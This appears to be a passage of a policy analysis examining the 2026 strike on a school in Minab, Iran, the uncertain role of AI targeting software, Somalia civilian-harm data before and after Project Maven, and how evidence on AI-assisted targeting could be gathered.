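On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Sources differ on the death toll. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) attributes a toll of 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12, to UN and Iranian officials. A July letter from senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children. If those reports are right, the senators wrote, the strike was the American military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a toll.

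The school is less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. If the targeting data still treated the building as part of the base, the data was roughly a decade out of date. Better information was easy to find. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters' finding that the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils.

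By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike and pointed to outdated targeting data. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a kind of human error common in wartime. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was old. *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, repeated that report. PressTV is a poor source on its own, but Wilbanks and Chappell give the same account of the warnings.

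**AI's role is still unknown.** Hudson writes that the Maven Smart System supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so it would be surprising if it had no part in this one. But "supported" could mean that the software proposed the target, or only that it displayed a target someone had entered years before. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed over-reliance on AI, as well as old intelligence and warnings that were ignored. Over-reliance is different from a software fault, since people can rely too much on a tool that works as designed.

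Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported that month. These statements do little to settle what role, if any, the companies' software played. The evidence that could settle it is in the military's logs, which a supplier may not have access to.

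**The inquiry has been slow.** The military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, according to Associated Press (2026). The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, but has not named the general. CNN reported that the findings reached Central Command in April. An American official said the later delay was because the findings needed further examination, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally have carried out a third phase of damage assessment, but the official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand for publication on 13 July, but the findings were still unpublished in late November.

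The reported failures would have tested different safeguards.

| Reported failure | Safeguard it would have tested | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Old data placed the school inside the base | Target verification with recent imagery | The date of the image behind the label |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Oversight, with doubtful cases referred upward | Who dismissed the warning, when and why |
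| Staff missed or disregarded the public website | An independent check | The second source and what it showed |
| Staff relied too much on AI, if they did | Testing on out-of-date entries; a flag giving the date of the source | The tool's version, output and test results |

The White House had not yet rescinded the 2024 framework on the day of the strike, but the framework's clause on estimates would not have applied if AI had been used only to label the school as military.

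As with the bakery mistaken for a weapons store, a better casualty estimate would not have saved the children if staff believed the school was a naval building. Even if a tool had counted everyone in the school correctly, staff would have taken them for sailors, and the estimate of civilian deaths could have been zero for a strike that killed at least 165 people.

If the building had been correctly labeled as a school, the ordinary method would probably have protected it. Schools belong on the no-strike list, and a building so close to the base would very likely have fallen inside the widest hazard area for a strike on the base. Analysts would then have had to look for a weapon or aiming point that spared it. An AI tool could also have helped by detecting that the people arriving each morning were children. But somebody would have had to treat this as evidence against the label and send it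 back to the analysts who identified the target, rather than enter a number in the worksheet.

Just Security treats the naval buildings on the block as lawful targets, so the legal argument is about the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The website and the decade-old wall make that hard to dispute, unless the inquiry finds a reason nobody could have checked.

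Hudson wants Congress to require the military to temporarily stop using the relevant AI system in comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, with an independent review. The Red Cross has similarly recommended re-testing or suspending AI systems when there are concerns about their reliability. A halt makes sense if a fault could recur the next day. But the military would first have to know which system was relevant, and after al-Rawi's death it said it could not tell.

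### Early use of Maven in Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes civilian harm more or less common. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (The Intercept and Airwars, November 2026) compares two periods in Somalia, before and after the military introduced Maven's image recognition at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last two rows, which are calculated from those figures.

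| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Deaths expected in the second period at the earlier rate | | 60 |

The larger number of strikes alone would explain about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the fractions represent about nine of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a difference at least that large would occur by chance roughly one time in four.

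At about the same time, in March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, a now-retired general who headed American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets had "changed dramatically". Shabibi acknowledges this change and adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

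The looser rules began in March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under both sets of rules. Splitting that period at the rule change would help separate the effect of the rules from that of Maven. If harm per strike rose that spring and then stayed level, the rules would be the more likely cause. If it rose only after December, that would point more toward Maven. There might be too few strikes in those nine months to tell.

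The data are uneven too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. It lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents with at least fair evidence. The study's minimums total 104 in only four years, more than the low end of that range for the whole campaign, so the study probably includes some weaker allegations. Including them is reasonable if the study treats both periods alike, but a change in how thoroughly people reported strikes could still look like a change in harm.

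Above all, the military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven. Shabibi concedes that this makes AI's role nearly impossible to establish in enough cases. The headline suggests a causal link that the figures cannot support. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound, but it applies only to public evidence, and there is equally little proof that Maven increased harm. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures. The article includes no response from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny.

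The article also describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. In a test of image recognition, this detection would count as a success because there was a vehicle, but whether its occupants were civilians was a separate judgment.

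Anyone studying later AI tools would again have to separate their effect from that of new rules. On 30 January 2025, Trump brought back his first-term rules for strikes on terrorist targets, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Researchers would also have less information, because Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and harm assessments in 2025. It has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), which also reports the end of that sharing.

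### Fewer people to check, and an AI assistant

The Pentagon has lost many of the people who would check estimates against what happened. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased official report described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

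The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm had 11 objectives, and the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported in May that none was fully met on time. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven and partly completed four, and a data platform was on track for first use that October. Then officials proposed major changes to the programme. The Secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already ended the platform's funding, stopped steering committee meetings and lost or reassigned staff. The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with its legally required instruction on civilian harm.

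Some of this began before 2025. The inspector general also blamed slow hiring and weak guidance from the steering committee, which did not assign the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. But The Intercept (2026) reported that Wes Bryant, who used to run the centre's harm assessments, called the findings a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

The department, by contrast, maintains that all its operations in 2025 followed established best practices. Airwars quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as telling a congressional hearing in May 2026 that "no country on planet Earth" does more to keep civilian harm low. The department's policy chief partly agreed with the inspector general and said that reviews of the centre and related policy were under way, but he saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law.

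An AI assistant could help with the slow work of matching relatives' messages in Arabic with strike logs, and it could search far more video than nine people can. But if it examines the same video with a model similar to the one that supplied the estimate, it may miss the same people and confirm the original mistake. The El Burr strike would make a good test, because reviewers found another victim by looking again at old video with new methods. The military could give the assistant a set of such cases, without the later findings, and see how many of the missed deaths it found. Scrapping the records database makes that harder, since somebody would have to collect the old cases again.

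### What data would show whether AI helps

Simply comparing strikes that used AI with strikes that did not could give the wrong answer, because staff may use AI for harder targets. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Strikes without AI | Civilians harmed in | Strikes with AI | Civilians harmed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 75 | 4 (5%) | 25 | 1 (4%) |
| Towns | 25 | 8 (32%) | 75 | 18 (24%) |
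| All | 100 | 12 (12%) | 100 | 19 (19%) |

AI-assisted strikes look worse overall, even though they did better in both open country and towns. With different numbers, a harmful tool could look safe in the same way. A fair comparison needs a record of each strike's target type, the approval rules that applied, and what AI contributed.

Comparing two estimates for the same house would be better. Before each planned strike, software could save both the AI tool's occupancy figure and the one from the regional table. Staff would later establish how many people had been there for a random sample of houses, not only those where someone had reported harm. The sample should include houses where commanders called off the strike, since the residents are alive to answer questions.

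If the tool came closer to the truth in 40 of 60 houses and the table in the other 20, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only one or two times in 100. The tool could still be more dangerous if those 20 houses were the crowded ones. The results should also give the number of people each method missed and how often its estimate fell on the wrong side of an approval limit. Only actual strikes can test the rest of the calculation, such as whether a quarter of the people in the outer part of the hazard area become casualties.

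Much of this would have to stay secret, but a command could publish yearly totals without naming a target or describing a sensor. The totals could show how many estimates used AI, how many of those the command later checked, and how many of the checked estimates were too low. Until 2025, Africa Command published casualty estimates for its strikes, which revealed more about individual attacks than these totals would.
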